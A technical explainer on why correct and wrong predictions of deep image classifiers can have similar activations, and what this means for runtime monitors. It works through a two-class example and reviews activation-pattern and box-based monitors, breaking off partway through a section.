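# Why correct and incorrect predictions can look alike inside a deep classifier, and what this means for monitors that watch activations

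## How a classifier reaches a prediction and how a monitor reads its activations

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most current classifiers for images and text are deep neural networks, which turn the input into a prediction through a long series of calculations. The intermediate numbers in this process are the network's activations. Where a wrong prediction could hurt someone, as in a car or an aircraft, engineers may add a runtime monitor, a second program that checks the classifier while it is in use and raises an alarm when a prediction seems unreliable. Many monitors rely on activations looking unusual when the classifier is wrong, but they often don't when the input is similar to the training data.

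### From an image to a label

The network receives a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, and passes the list through a sequence of layers, each made of units called neurons. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes the simplest design, in which a neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a non-linear rule, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is that neuron's activation. Training uses labelled examples to adjust the weights until the predicted labels mostly match the true ones.

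The last hidden layer, just before the output, is the penultimate layer. Its activations for one input form the feature vector, written h. In real networks h often has hundreds or thousands of entries. A final linear layer, the head, then computes one score per class, called a logit:

logits = W h + b

Each row of the table W holds the weights for one class, and b adds a constant per class. Suppose a toy network has only two activations at the penultimate layer, and for some photograph h = (2, 1). With made-up weights, the head computes:

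- cat: 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 0 = 3
- dog: 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 1 = 2
- truck: −1 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 0 = −1

The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probability of class c is e^(logit of c) / Σ e^(logit of k), summed over all classes k. Here the three powers are about 20.1, 7.4 and 0.4, which give probabilities of 0.72 for cat, 0.27 for dog and 0.01 for truck. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, here "cat". That largest probability, 0.72, is the softmax confidence.

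The head's only input is the feature vector h, so two images with the same h get the same logits, confidence and label, whatever they show.

### Right and wrong predictions, class by class

Take 300 invented test images, 100 from each class, and count how the classifier labels them:

| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| Dog | 12 | 87 | 1 |
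| Truck | 1 | 2 | 97 |

The 90 cats the classifier labels "cat" are true positives for the class cat. The 10 cats it labels "dog" or "truck" are false negatives, and the 13 dogs and trucks it labels "cat" are false positives.

Each mistake counts as both a false negative and a false positive. A cat labelled "dog", for example, is a false negative for cat and a false positive for dog. The two totals across all classes must therefore be equal, and here there are 10 + 13 + 3 = 26 false negatives and 13 + 11 + 2 = 26 false positives. We can compare a mislabelled cat with two groups of correct predictions, correctly labelled cats and correctly labelled dogs, and it may resemble one group but not the other.

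A monitor is itself a classifier, since it sorts predictions into reliable and unreliable ones, so its positives and negatives are easy to confuse with those of the classifier it watches. *SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) uses "false negative" for a mislabelled training image when building the monitor, and for a wrong prediction that the monitor lets through when testing it. Papers also disagree on which side is positive. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) counts unsafe inputs as the monitor's positives and mentions that the reverse convention exists, while the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) counts normal inputs as positives. Plainer names for the monitor's outcomes avoid this confusion. A caught error is a wrong prediction that sets off the alarm, a missed error is a wrong prediction that does not, and a false alarm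 is an alarm over a correct prediction.

### What a runtime monitor does

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) categorizes monitors as fault-tolerance mechanisms. They leave the classifier unchanged and try to stop its errors from spreading through the rest of the system. After an alarm, the system might hand control to a human or fall back on other sensors.

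A monitor cannot check a network's predictions directly, because the true label is not available at run time. In much conventional software, as Cheng and colleagues explain in their tutorial, a runtime check can measure the state of the system and test it against a specification. A network that detects pedestrians has no such reference, so engineers must find its errors indirectly. They can compare the prediction with data from a second sensor, with background knowledge such as Newton's laws, or with the predictions for earlier frames. They can also examine how the network reached its decision, an option that exists only for neural networks. Monitors that do this fall into three groups, according to what they measure and what data they need.

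**Scores of unusual activations.** Engineers run the training images through the finished classifier once more and record the activations, usually at the penultimate layer. At run time the monitor measures how far the new activations lie from the recorded ones. For a single neuron this is easy: if its values follow a bell curve, about 99.7% of them lie within three standard deviations of the mean, and a value outside that range is suspicious. But checking neurons one at a time misses odd combinations. Suppose two activations always rise and fall together in training. An image that makes one high and the other low would pass both separate checks, though no training image produced anything like it. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

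distance(h) = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary together. The formula gives the distance to the nearest class average, counting a deviation as larger when it doesn't fit the usual pattern of variation. Other monitors in this group store patterns of active and inactive neurons, as in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018).

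**Softmax confidence.** The simplest monitor ignores the hidden layers and raises an alarm when the largest class probability is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made this the standard baseline with *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They found that wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than correct ones, even though confidence is a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, their classifier's wrong predictions still had an average confidence of 80%. Softmax also divides 100% among the known classes even when none of them fits. When Cheng and colleagues showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the largest probability was between 0.95 and 1 for around 4,000 of them.

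A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input and is trained on predictions already known to be right or wrong. It learns whatever separates the two groups, whether or not the activations are unusual. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) presents an early relative called ConfidNet, a five-layer network attached to the classifier's penultimate layer. One version was trained on right-or-wrong labels, but the main version learns to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. In the toy example above, the softmax confidence is 0.72, but if the photograph shows a dog, the true-class probability is only 0.27. A true-class probability above one half guarantees a correct prediction, because no other class can then have a higher one. The true class is unknown at run time, so ConfidNet has to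 estimate its probability from the activations.

Researchers now train probes on language models too. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes one that reads a model's activations while the model works through a problem and predicts whether the final answer will be right. The paper also warns that a probe can score well by detecting only the length of the model's reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem, since all three help to predict correctness.

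### Measuring how well a monitor ranks errors

All three groups of monitor produce a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers commonly use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct prediction.

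Suppose a classifier makes two errors, which the monitor gives suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct predictions, which it scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each error with each correct prediction gives six pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the error has the higher score. The error at 0.9 scores higher than all three correct predictions, and the error at 0.4 scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

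In use, the monitor's results still depend on the threshold. With an alarm above 0.5, this monitor catches one error, misses one and raises one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both errors with the same single false alarm, while raising it to 0.7 removes the false alarm but still misses one error. The AUROC is the same in all three cases. It also stays the same whether errors are called positives or negatives, provided the scores are flipped to match, so the disagreement over naming doesn't affect it.

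Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.93 for softmax confidence as a detector of errors on CIFAR-10. That is a good ranking, but AUROC does not account for how rare errors are. Their classifier was wrong on about 5% of the test images. Suppose a monitor for such a classifier catches 80% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 10% of the correct predictions. Out of 1,000 predictions, it would flag 40 errors and 95 correct predictions, so most of its alarms would be false.

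### The assumption that errors look unusual

A probe needs labelled errors, and these are scarce. A classifier accurate enough to deploy makes few mistakes, and it makes the fewest on its own training images, which are the most readily available labelled data. Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, identifies the need for examples of failure as the main difficulty in training a detector on activations, and adds rotated, noisy and deliberately manipulated images to get more of them. The results were unstable, with AUROCs of 0.50, 0.91 and 0.96 across three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. In the same experiments, softmax confidence scored 0.505 on CIFAR-10, far below the 0.93 reported by Hendrycks and Gimpel, which is a reason to be wary of the whole comparison.

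A monitor that scores unusual activations can be built from the training data alone, without labelled errors. It relies on the atypicality assumption, which is that wrong predictions come with activations unlike those of correct predictions. If this holds, a good description of normal activations is enough, and everything outside it is suspect. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes having no examples of unsafe inputs as the usual setting in recent research. It also states a version of the assumption, that the representation of a misclassified input "is likely not similar to other representatives of its class". Even if that is true, it may not help, because at run time the monitor compares the input with the predicted class. A dog labelled "cat" is compared with the recognised cats, and its activations can be very like theirs while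 being quite unlike those of the recognised dogs.

Inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes also support the assumption. These inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning they do not come from the same source as the training data. According to Yang and colleagues, distance-based detectors rely on the idea that these inputs lie relatively far from the centres of the known classes. Such inputs often do. When Ferreira and colleagues tested classifiers on images from other datasets, the two monitors based on activations ranked ahead of those based on softmax confidence and logits.

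A monitor that uses the Mahalanobis distance can miss inputs from classes the classifier was never trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, because learning to tell cats from airplanes and trucks does not require learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

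Unknown classes are a favourable test because every prediction on them is wrong. A classifier with no class "dog" cannot label a dog correctly. When the class is known, a classifier can be right about an input unlike its training data and wrong about one that resembles it. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps. At the strongest setting, the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 93.7% to 37.9%, yet it still labelled one badly overexposed cat correctly. It misclassified an unaltered picture of a frog that was similar to the training data. A monitor that flagged all unfamiliar images and no familiar ones would have raised a false alarm on the cat and missed the error on the frog.

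Such cases are common. At a milder brightness setting, the classifier was still right 80.4% of the time, so if the monitor flagged all of those images, about four in five alarms would be false. On the unaltered images, the classifier was right 93.7% of the time, so a monitor that passed everything familiar would miss 63 errors in every thousand images. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors on catching wrong predictions, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that current measures still largely treat detecting foreign inputs and predicting errors as separate tasks.

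The frog is the harder case for the atypicality assumption. The image comes from the same distribution as the training data, so a monitor can detect the error only if the error itself makes the activations atypical. Cheng and colleagues observe that the monitoring methods in their tutorial mostly leave the treatment of misclassified in-distribution inputs unspecified. Ferreira and colleagues compared such inputs with correct predictions on CIFAR-10 and found that the feature vectors of true positives and false negatives can be very similar.

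## A two-class example in which errors look typical

This section works through a classifier with two classes and a single activation in full to show why correct and incorrect predictions can look so similar. This is harder to show in a real network, which has many more activations.

### One activation, two classes

Suppose the penultimate layer produces one number, h. For inputs of class A, h is normally distributed with mean +1 and standard deviation 1, and for class B it has mean −1 and the same standard deviation. The classes are equally common, so the best rule is to label an input A if h is above 0 and B if it is below. The classifier is wrong when h falls more than one standard deviation from its class mean toward the other class, which happens for 15.9% of inputs. More training would not help, because the two distributions overlap and h is the head's only input.

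Now take only the inputs labelled A, which are those with h above 0. (The inputs labelled B are their mirror image.) Some of them really belong to B. The chance of that at a given h is the height of B's curve divided by the summed heights of both curves. B's curve is e^(−2h) times as high as A's, so

P(wrong | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(2h))

This probability falls steadily as h moves away from the boundary. The distance from A's mean, which a monitor of unusual activations would measure, first falls and then rises:

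| Input labelled A | h | Distance from A's mean | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the boundary | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Average error | 0.53 | 0.47 | 26% |
| At A's mean | 1 | 0 | 12% |
| Average correct prediction | 1.29 | 0.29 | 7% |
| Far from the boundary | 2.5 | 1.50 | 0.7% |

Most B inputs that cross the boundary land close to it, so the average error is at 0.53, less than half a standard deviation from A's mean. The input at 2.5 is three times as far from that mean, yet it is almost certainly classified correctly. A monitor that flags inputs far from A's mean therefore cannot flag the average error without also flagging the input at 2.5. Even for inputs exactly at A's mean, which are as typical of A as possible, the classifier is wrong 12% of the time.

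### How well different scores rank the errors

Among the inputs labelled A, distance from A's mean predicts errors no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Inputs at 0.5 and 1.5 are equally far from the mean and get the same score, though the label is wrong for 27% of those at 0.5 and only 5% of those at 1.5. Between the boundary and the mean, the risk of error rises with distance from the mean, but beyond the mean it falls, and here the two effects cancel almost exactly.

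Closeness to the boundary predicts errors much better, with an AUROC of 0.80. Softmax confidence gives the same ranking if the head fits the two curves correctly, because the confidence for an input labelled A is then 1 − P(wrong | h), which rises with h.

The AUROC of exactly one half depends on where the monitor puts its reference point. It rises to 0.64 if the monitor measures distance from the average recognised A, at 1.29, and to 0.79 if the reference point is at 2. The score improves because fewer inputs lie beyond the reference point as it moves outwards, so a large distance increasingly indicates that an input is near the boundary, rather than that it is atypical.

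A monitor could also ignore the label and flag values of h that are rare among all inputs. Its AUROC is 0.20, much worse than guessing. The two bell curves merge into a single hump that peaks at h = 0, so inputs with the most common activations are the most likely to be misclassified, and the monitor ranks inputs in exactly the reverse order of risk. On naturally altered photographs, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) likewise found that typicality relative to the whole training set was misleading in cases where typicality relative to the predicted class still tracked errors.

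*Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (2020) reaches the opposite conclusion about density. It fits a mixture of bell curves to a network's features and concludes that misclassified inputs consistently lie outside the training distribution, so their low probability can be used to detect them. Some of the errors it studies involve inputs from a different distribution or deliberately manipulated inputs, which may be atypical for those reasons, but the paper makes the same claim about ordinary test errors.

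The two-class example can also produce that result if the class means are moved from ±1 to ±3, which leaves a nearly empty gap between the classes. The classifier then misclassifies only 0.13% of inputs, and these lie in the gap. The average error is 2.7 standard deviations from the mean of the predicted class, further than more than 99% of correct predictions. Distance from that mean now has an AUROC of 0.99, and closeness to the boundary is only slightly better. The atypicality assumption therefore holds when errors fall between well-separated classes, but fails when the classes overlap. Measurements are needed to determine which case a real network resembles.

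### Density and the probability of error

Typicality depends on the density p(h), which measures how often the network produces activations like h. The error rate at h is P(wrong | h), the probability that the predicted label is wrong given those activations. Inputs can rank differently on the two. With class means at ±1, an input at 0.5 is more common than one at 2.5 but also more likely to be misclassified.

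Research on classifiers that can abstain has long distinguished two reasons to do so. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls it ambiguity rejection when the classifier cannot recover the right label in that region, for instance because the classes overlap, and novelty rejection when the input is too unlike the training data. Every input in the two-class example comes from the training distribution, so all the errors are cases of ambiguity, whereas a distance monitor detects novelty. According to the survey, a rejector built separately from the classifier typically handles only novelty, because it can only compare an input with the training set.

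Engineers who use a classifier's uncertainty to detect foreign inputs make the same mistake in reverse. Li and colleagues object that a photograph can be ambiguous between two known classes without being foreign.

C. K. Chow's 1970 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), gives the best rule for rejecting ambiguous inputs. The classifier should accept an input if its largest class probability is at least 1 − t, and reject it otherwise, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. No other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections. If a correct answer incurs no loss, t is the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. The rule does not depend on how common the input is.

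One of Chow's own illustrations uses two bell curves of equal width, and the present example is a case of it. The rule rejects every input for which

|h| < ½ ln(1/t − 1)

Suppose that handing an input to a human is a fifth as bad as an error, so that t = 0.2. The classifier then rejects everything within 0.69 of the boundary, which is 33% of all inputs. Wrong answers fall from 15.9% of all inputs to 4.5%, but about two thirds of the rejected inputs would have received the right label. That share rises to four in five at the edge of the rejected region. Chow proved that each further rejection avoids t errors on average, so widening the region here would give up about four correct answers for each error avoided.

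The rule needs true class probabilities, and a network supplies only estimates, but these don't have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when t = 0.2, it doesn't matter whether a probability is 0.88 or 0.96, as long as the estimate is correctly above 0.8.

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, reach the same rule through the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the prediction is correct and that it is wrong. Among all rules with a given false-alarm rate, the one that misses the fewest errors flags an input when this ratio is low:

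density among correct predictions / density among wrong predictions

Any score that always rises with this ratio is equally good. In the example the ratio rises with h, so no monitor that reads only h can do better than the AUROC of 0.80. Softmax confidence is optimal in the same sense whenever it equals the true probability that the prediction is correct. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that Chow's rule can always be written as a threshold on a density ratio.

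A distance monitor models only the numerator of the ratio. Heng and Soh added the denominator by measuring the distance to training images that the classifier gets right and subtracting the distance to those it gets wrong. They tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a network that labels 84% of them correctly. They measured the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over every possible share of predictions accepted. Using the labelled errors reduced this average from 4.0% to 2.6% for the Mahalanobis distance, and by almost as much for a score based on the nearest training images.

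### A ceiling for every monitor that reads h

A better score can raise a monitor's performance only so far. Let w(h) be the density of h among the wrong predictions and c(h) its density among the correct ones, both for inputs labelled A. Any monitor that reads h raises its alarm on some set R of values. It catches a share of the errors equal to the area under w over R, and its false-alarm rate is the area under c over R. Therefore

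caught-error rate − false-alarm rate = ∫_R (w(h) − c(h)) dh

Including a value of h where w is higher than c increases this difference, and including any other value reduces it or leaves it unchanged. The best R therefore consists of exactly the values where w is higher, and the difference it achieves is the total variation distance between the two densities:

TV = ½ ∫ |w(h) − c(h)| dh

The distance is 0 when the densities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) proves the equivalent statement that, for any detector of classification errors, the missed-error rate and the false-alarm rate sum to at least 1 − TV.

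In the example, w is higher than c for h between 0 and 0.83. A monitor that flags this range catches 79% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 33%, and the difference, 0.46, is the ceiling. Out of 1,000 inputs labelled A, it would catch 125 of the 159 errors and raise false alarms on 275 of the 841 correct predictions. At the cut-off of 0.83, the probability of error equals the classifier's overall error rate, 15.9%, because the two densities are equal there. A monitor that uses the distance to A's mean catches about 68% of the errors at its best threshold but raises false alarms on about 60% of the correct predictions, a difference of only 0.08.

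The total variation distance also limits the AUROC, which cannot exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) applies this bound to distinguishing machine-written text from human writing. In this example the bound is 0.86, but the best score reaches an AUROC of only 0.80.

The ceiling applies to a distance score, softmax confidence and even a probe trained on a million labelled errors. Only information that is not in h can raise it, such as data from a second sensor, the previous video frame or an earlier layer. A low AUROC may therefore mean that the monitor uses the activations poorly, or that the activations contain little information about errors. These cases are hard to tell apart in a real network, because nobody knows w and c, and errors are too scarce to estimate w well. Granese and colleagues instead estimate the probability of error from the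 softmax output.

### Which correct predictions to compare errors with

Any statement that errors resemble correct predictions depends on which correct predictions it refers to. Three groups matter for class A:

| Group | True class | Label | Range of h | Average h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives of A | A | A | above 0 | 1.29 |
| False negatives of A | A | B | below 0 | −0.53 |
| False positives of A | B | A | above 0 | 0.53 |

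True positives and false negatives of A both belong to class A but lie on opposite sides of the boundary. No value of h occurs in both groups, so the total variation distance between them is 1. This holds with any number of activations, because inputs with the same feature vector always get the same prediction. The groups can be similar only in the sense that they lie close together. In the example, 58% of the false negatives and 18% of the true positives are within 0.5 of the boundary.

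A monitor cannot use this perfect separation, because the rule that separates the groups, "h is below 0", just restates the classifier's decision. The rule shows that a prediction is wrong only if the input is already known to belong to A, and a monitor with that information would not need the activations.

The monitor has access to the predicted class at run time. When that class is A, the monitor must distinguish true positives of A from false positives of A, which lie on the same side of the boundary. Two such inputs can have exactly the same h, and then no function of h can separate them. The ceiling of 0.46 applies to this comparison. A false negative of A must be compared with true positives of B, because the classifier predicts B for it.

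Whether an error looks unusual depends on what it is compared with. In the example, labelling an input A when h is above 0 is the same as choosing the class with the nearer mean. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that when training continues for long enough, deep networks' decisions on test images increasingly match this rule applied to the penultimate layer. Under this rule, every misclassified input is closer to the mean of the class it was mistaken for than to that of its own class.

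### What changes with many activations

A real feature vector has hundreds of entries, and most of them may carry no information about whether a particular prediction is right. We can extend the example with 511 more activations, each distributed as N(0, 1) for both classes. The head gives them no weight, so the labels, the confidence and the AUROC of 0.80 do not change.

Each new activation adds 1 on average to the squared distance from A's mean, so the total is about 512, and random variation in the new activations moves it up or down by about 32. The original activation contributes 0.42 on average for an error and 0.71 for a correct prediction. This difference, which puts errors closer to the mean than correct predictions, is too small to detect against the random variation. Almost every input lies near a shell with a radius of √512, or about 23, around the mean of its class, and hardly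 any lie near the mean. *SCOPED* (2025) uses this property of high-dimensional bell curves to explain why the most probable point of a distribution can be atypical.

The extra activations reduce the AUROC of distance most where it was high without them. With the class means at ±3, adding the 511 uninformative activations lowers it from 0.99 to about 0.56, although the errors still lie in the gap between the classes.

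The Mahalanobis distance does not prevent this, because it divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction. As *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) explains, this gives directions with a small variance a large weight. An activation that barely varies adds as much to the average distance as one that separates the classes. In one test with foreign images, *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) found that only the 120 directions of greatest variance distinguished them from familiar ones. The remaining directions contributed much of the total distance and kept the AUROC at 0.75. Li and colleagues improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most relevant directions. But they had to use the foreign images to choose those directions, and directions that suited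 one set made detection worse on others.

Subtraction offers a way out that needs no such choice. In the example, take the squared distance to B's mean and subtract the squared distance to A's mean. The 511 uninformative activations add the same amount to both distances and cancel, which leaves

(h + 1)² − (h − 1)² = 4h

This ranks inputs in exactly the same order as closeness to the boundary. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance* proposes a related correction, the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single bell curve fitted to all the training data. With the means at ±1, this subtraction also removes the uninformative activations and moves the effective reference point from 1 to 2, which gives an AUROC of 0.79.

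Additional activations can also raise the ceiling on a monitor's performance. They do so if they behave differently for right and wrong predictions, and they never lower it, because the monitor can ignore them. Suppose one activation recorded glare, and glare made mistakes more likely in both classes equally. The activation would favour neither label, so a linear head would not use it and softmax confidence would not reflect it, but a monitor that read it could catch errors that confidence misses. The two-class calculation cannot show whether real networks keep such information in directions that softmax confidence ignores, or why their classes overlap, because both depend on the images and the training.

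## Early monitors that store the activation patterns of training images

Between 2018 and 2021, three groups of researchers built monitors that applied the atypicality assumption to real image classifiers. Each monitor stores the activations that training images produced and raises an alarm when a new image's activations don't match them. Storing misclassified training images as normal would make the monitor accept errors, so the 2018 and 2019 designs leave them out. The 2021 design stores them separately, which makes it possible to see where correct and incorrect predictions overlap.

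### On/off patterns

In their 2018 paper, Cheng and colleagues reduce each neuron to a single bit, which is 1 if its activation is above zero and 0 otherwise. A layer of 40 neurons gives a pattern of 40 bits. For each class, they store the patterns of the training images in that class that the classifier labels correctly. At run time, the monitor checks whether the new image's pattern is among those stored for the predicted class.

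The monitor also accepts patterns within a set Hamming distance of a stored one, because there are about a trillion possible 40-bit patterns and an ordinary image can differ from every training image in a bit or two. Hamming distance is the number of bits in which two patterns differ. If the record contains 001, allowing a distance of 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons, each stored pattern has 40 others at distance 1 and 780 at distance 2. Cheng and colleagues use labelled validation images to choose the distance, increasing it until an unmatched pattern is likely to mean a wrong prediction.

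The monitor uses a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that checks one bit at a time, to search this many patterns quickly. A lookup takes at most about one step per neuron, but the diagrams become impractical beyond roughly 200 neurons. For larger layers, the monitor watches only the neurons that most affect the class's score. At the penultimate layer, a neuron's effect is its weight in the head.

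This record leaves out the misclassified training images. Suppose 50 correctly classified cats and five dogs misclassified as cats all produce the same pattern. The monitor stores the pattern because of the 50 cats, and will then accept every later dog that produces it. It also doesn't store how often each pattern occurred, so it treats a pattern that almost always occurs with correct predictions the same as one that often occurs with wrong predictions.

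The bits also do not record how close an image is to the boundary between two classes, which was the best predictor of errors in the two-class example. In the toy network with the classes cat, dog and truck, the feature vector (2, 1) gives the label "cat" with a confidence of 0.72, and (2, 0.6) gives the same label with a confidence of 0.54. Both neurons are on in both cases, so the monitor cannot distinguish the two images.

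Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. The classifier mislabels 1.19% of the 10,000 validation images, which is 119 errors. The paper gives the share of images that the monitor flagged and the share of those that were errors. The remaining counts follow from these:

| Hamming distance | Images flagged | Caught errors | Missed errors | False alarms |
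|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 (31%) | 684 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 (63%) | 157 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 (84%) | 41 |

The paper highlights distance 2, where the monitor raises no alarm on 99.4% of the images and nearly a third of its alarms are correct, but it misses 84% of the errors. Each increase in the distance makes an alarm more likely to be correct but also causes the monitor to miss more errors.

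At distance 0, the monitor does better than the two-class example with means at ±1 would suggest. It catches 69% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 7%, a difference of 0.62. The ceiling on this difference for this layer must therefore be at least about 0.62, compared with 0.46 in the example. Many of this digit classifier's errors have unusual activations, as expected when classes are well separated and errors are rare, but 684 of the 766 alarms are still false.

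The other classifier distinguishes 43 German traffic signs. Here Cheng and colleagues built a monitor only for the stop sign and watched 21 of the 84 neurons in the penultimate layer. At distance 3 the monitor flagged 4.58% of the images, and 54.54% of those were misclassified. The published percentages fit a total of 240 images:

| Hamming distance | Images flagged | Caught errors |
|---|---|---|
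| 0 | 79 | 8 |
| 1 | 36 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 3 | 11 | 6 |

There were at least eight errors, because the monitor caught eight at distance 0. At distance 3 it missed at least two of them, or a quarter. The true share could be higher, since an error whose pattern exactly matches a stored one sets off no alarm at any distance. With so few errors, one such error would raise the share from a quarter to a third. The classifier's overall error rate of 3.27% would also give about eight errors in 240 images, but that rate covers all 43 signs and may not hold for stop signs.

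Leaving out misclassified training images can hardly have mattered for the traffic signs. The classifier labels 99.98% of its roughly 39,000 training images correctly, so it misclassifies fewer than ten across all 43 signs. The digit classifier misclassifies about 400 of its 60,000.

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the activation pattern really does lie outside the stored set. They argue that this certainty makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical detector. However, an alarm guarantees only that the pattern is new, and most of the alarms on MNIST were for correct predictions. The monitor guarantees nothing about inputs that do not raise an alarm.

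### Boxes around clusters of feature vectors

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) keep the activation values instead of reducing them to bits. For each class, they record the lowest and highest value that its training images produced at each neuron. These limits form a box. In their example with two neurons, the training images of one class have values between 0 and 0.04 at one neuron and between 0.27 and 0.39 at the other, so the box is a rectangle. If the classifier assigns a new image to this class, the monitor accepts the image if its values are (0.03, 0.35) and rejects it if they are (0.03, 0.45).

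A single box around a whole class may contain a lot of empty space. Henzinger and colleagues therefore use k-means to divide each class's feature vectors into clusters of nearby vectors, and draw a box around each cluster. They add clusters until another would bring too little improvement. At run time, the monitor accepts a prediction if the image's feature vector lies in any box of the predicted class. It can also watch several layers and accept the prediction only if the image passes this test at every layer.

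Boxes use much less memory and time than decision diagrams. A box needs only two numbers per neuron, however many training images it covers. When Henzinger and colleagues tried to store on/off patterns for all 84 neurons of the traffic-sign network, they ran out of memory. On MNIST, their box monitor checked 10,000 images at four layers in two seconds, while the pattern monitor took 17 seconds for one layer.

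Like Cheng and colleagues, they build the record only from correctly classified training images. They say in a footnote that this choice is not crucial for detecting new classes, but their experiments suggested that it reduces the share of wrong predictions the monitor accepts. They sort the feature vectors by true class, so including a dog that the network classified as "cat" could enlarge the boxes for "dog". If every such dog lay inside the boxes of the correctly recognised dogs, leaving it out would make little difference. The footnote therefore suggests that some misclassified images are atypical of their own class. The monitor may still miss them, because it compares each image with the boxes of its predicted class.

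Henzinger and colleagues discuss wrong predictions that fall inside a box. They assume that feature vectors are similar within a class and different between classes. Under this assumption, the monitor's training data should contain no vector similar to that of a wrong prediction, so they conclude that the box must be too coarse and propose clustering to fix it. But if the classes overlap, a wrong prediction can lie among correct ones, and tightening the box to exclude it excludes some of them too.

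In the two-class example with means at ±1, a box built from 1,000 correctly recognised inputs of A would run from about 0.003 to about 4.2. Almost every B input that the classifier labels A falls between these limits, so the monitor would catch only about one error in 200. The best monitor for this example flags everything below 0.83.

More training data makes the box worse at catching errors, because new correct predictions can only enlarge it. Henzinger and colleagues prove that once a box has stopped growing, it raises no false alarms, because it rejects only activations that correct predictions never produce. In the example, that box covers everything above 0, which is every input labelled A, so it catches no errors.

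*Outside the Box* does not measure this weakness separately. Henzinger and colleagues trained classifiers on some of the classes in four image collections and tested them on all the classes. They counted missed images from unknown classes together with missed ordinary mistakes on known ones, although they describe finding ordinary mistakes as a separate task, "failure prediction". Ferreira and colleagues later compared the box monitor with their own, SENA.

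### Separate boxes for wrong predictions

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, make use of the training images that the earlier monitors discard. For each class they build one set of boxes from images correctly labelled with that class and another from images of other classes wrongly given that label. These are the true positives and false positives of the class, the two groups that a monitor has to tell apart at run time. The monitor then gives one of three verdicts:

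- **Accept**, if the new feature vector lies only in a box for correct predictions.
- **Uncertain**, if it lies in boxes of both kinds.
- **Reject**, if it lies only in a box for wrong predictions or in no box at all.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the construction with a small two-output network. It assigns six training inputs to class 1, four of them correctly. The correct ones have outputs (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). The two wrong ones, at (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381), lie between the lower and upper pairs of correct ones.

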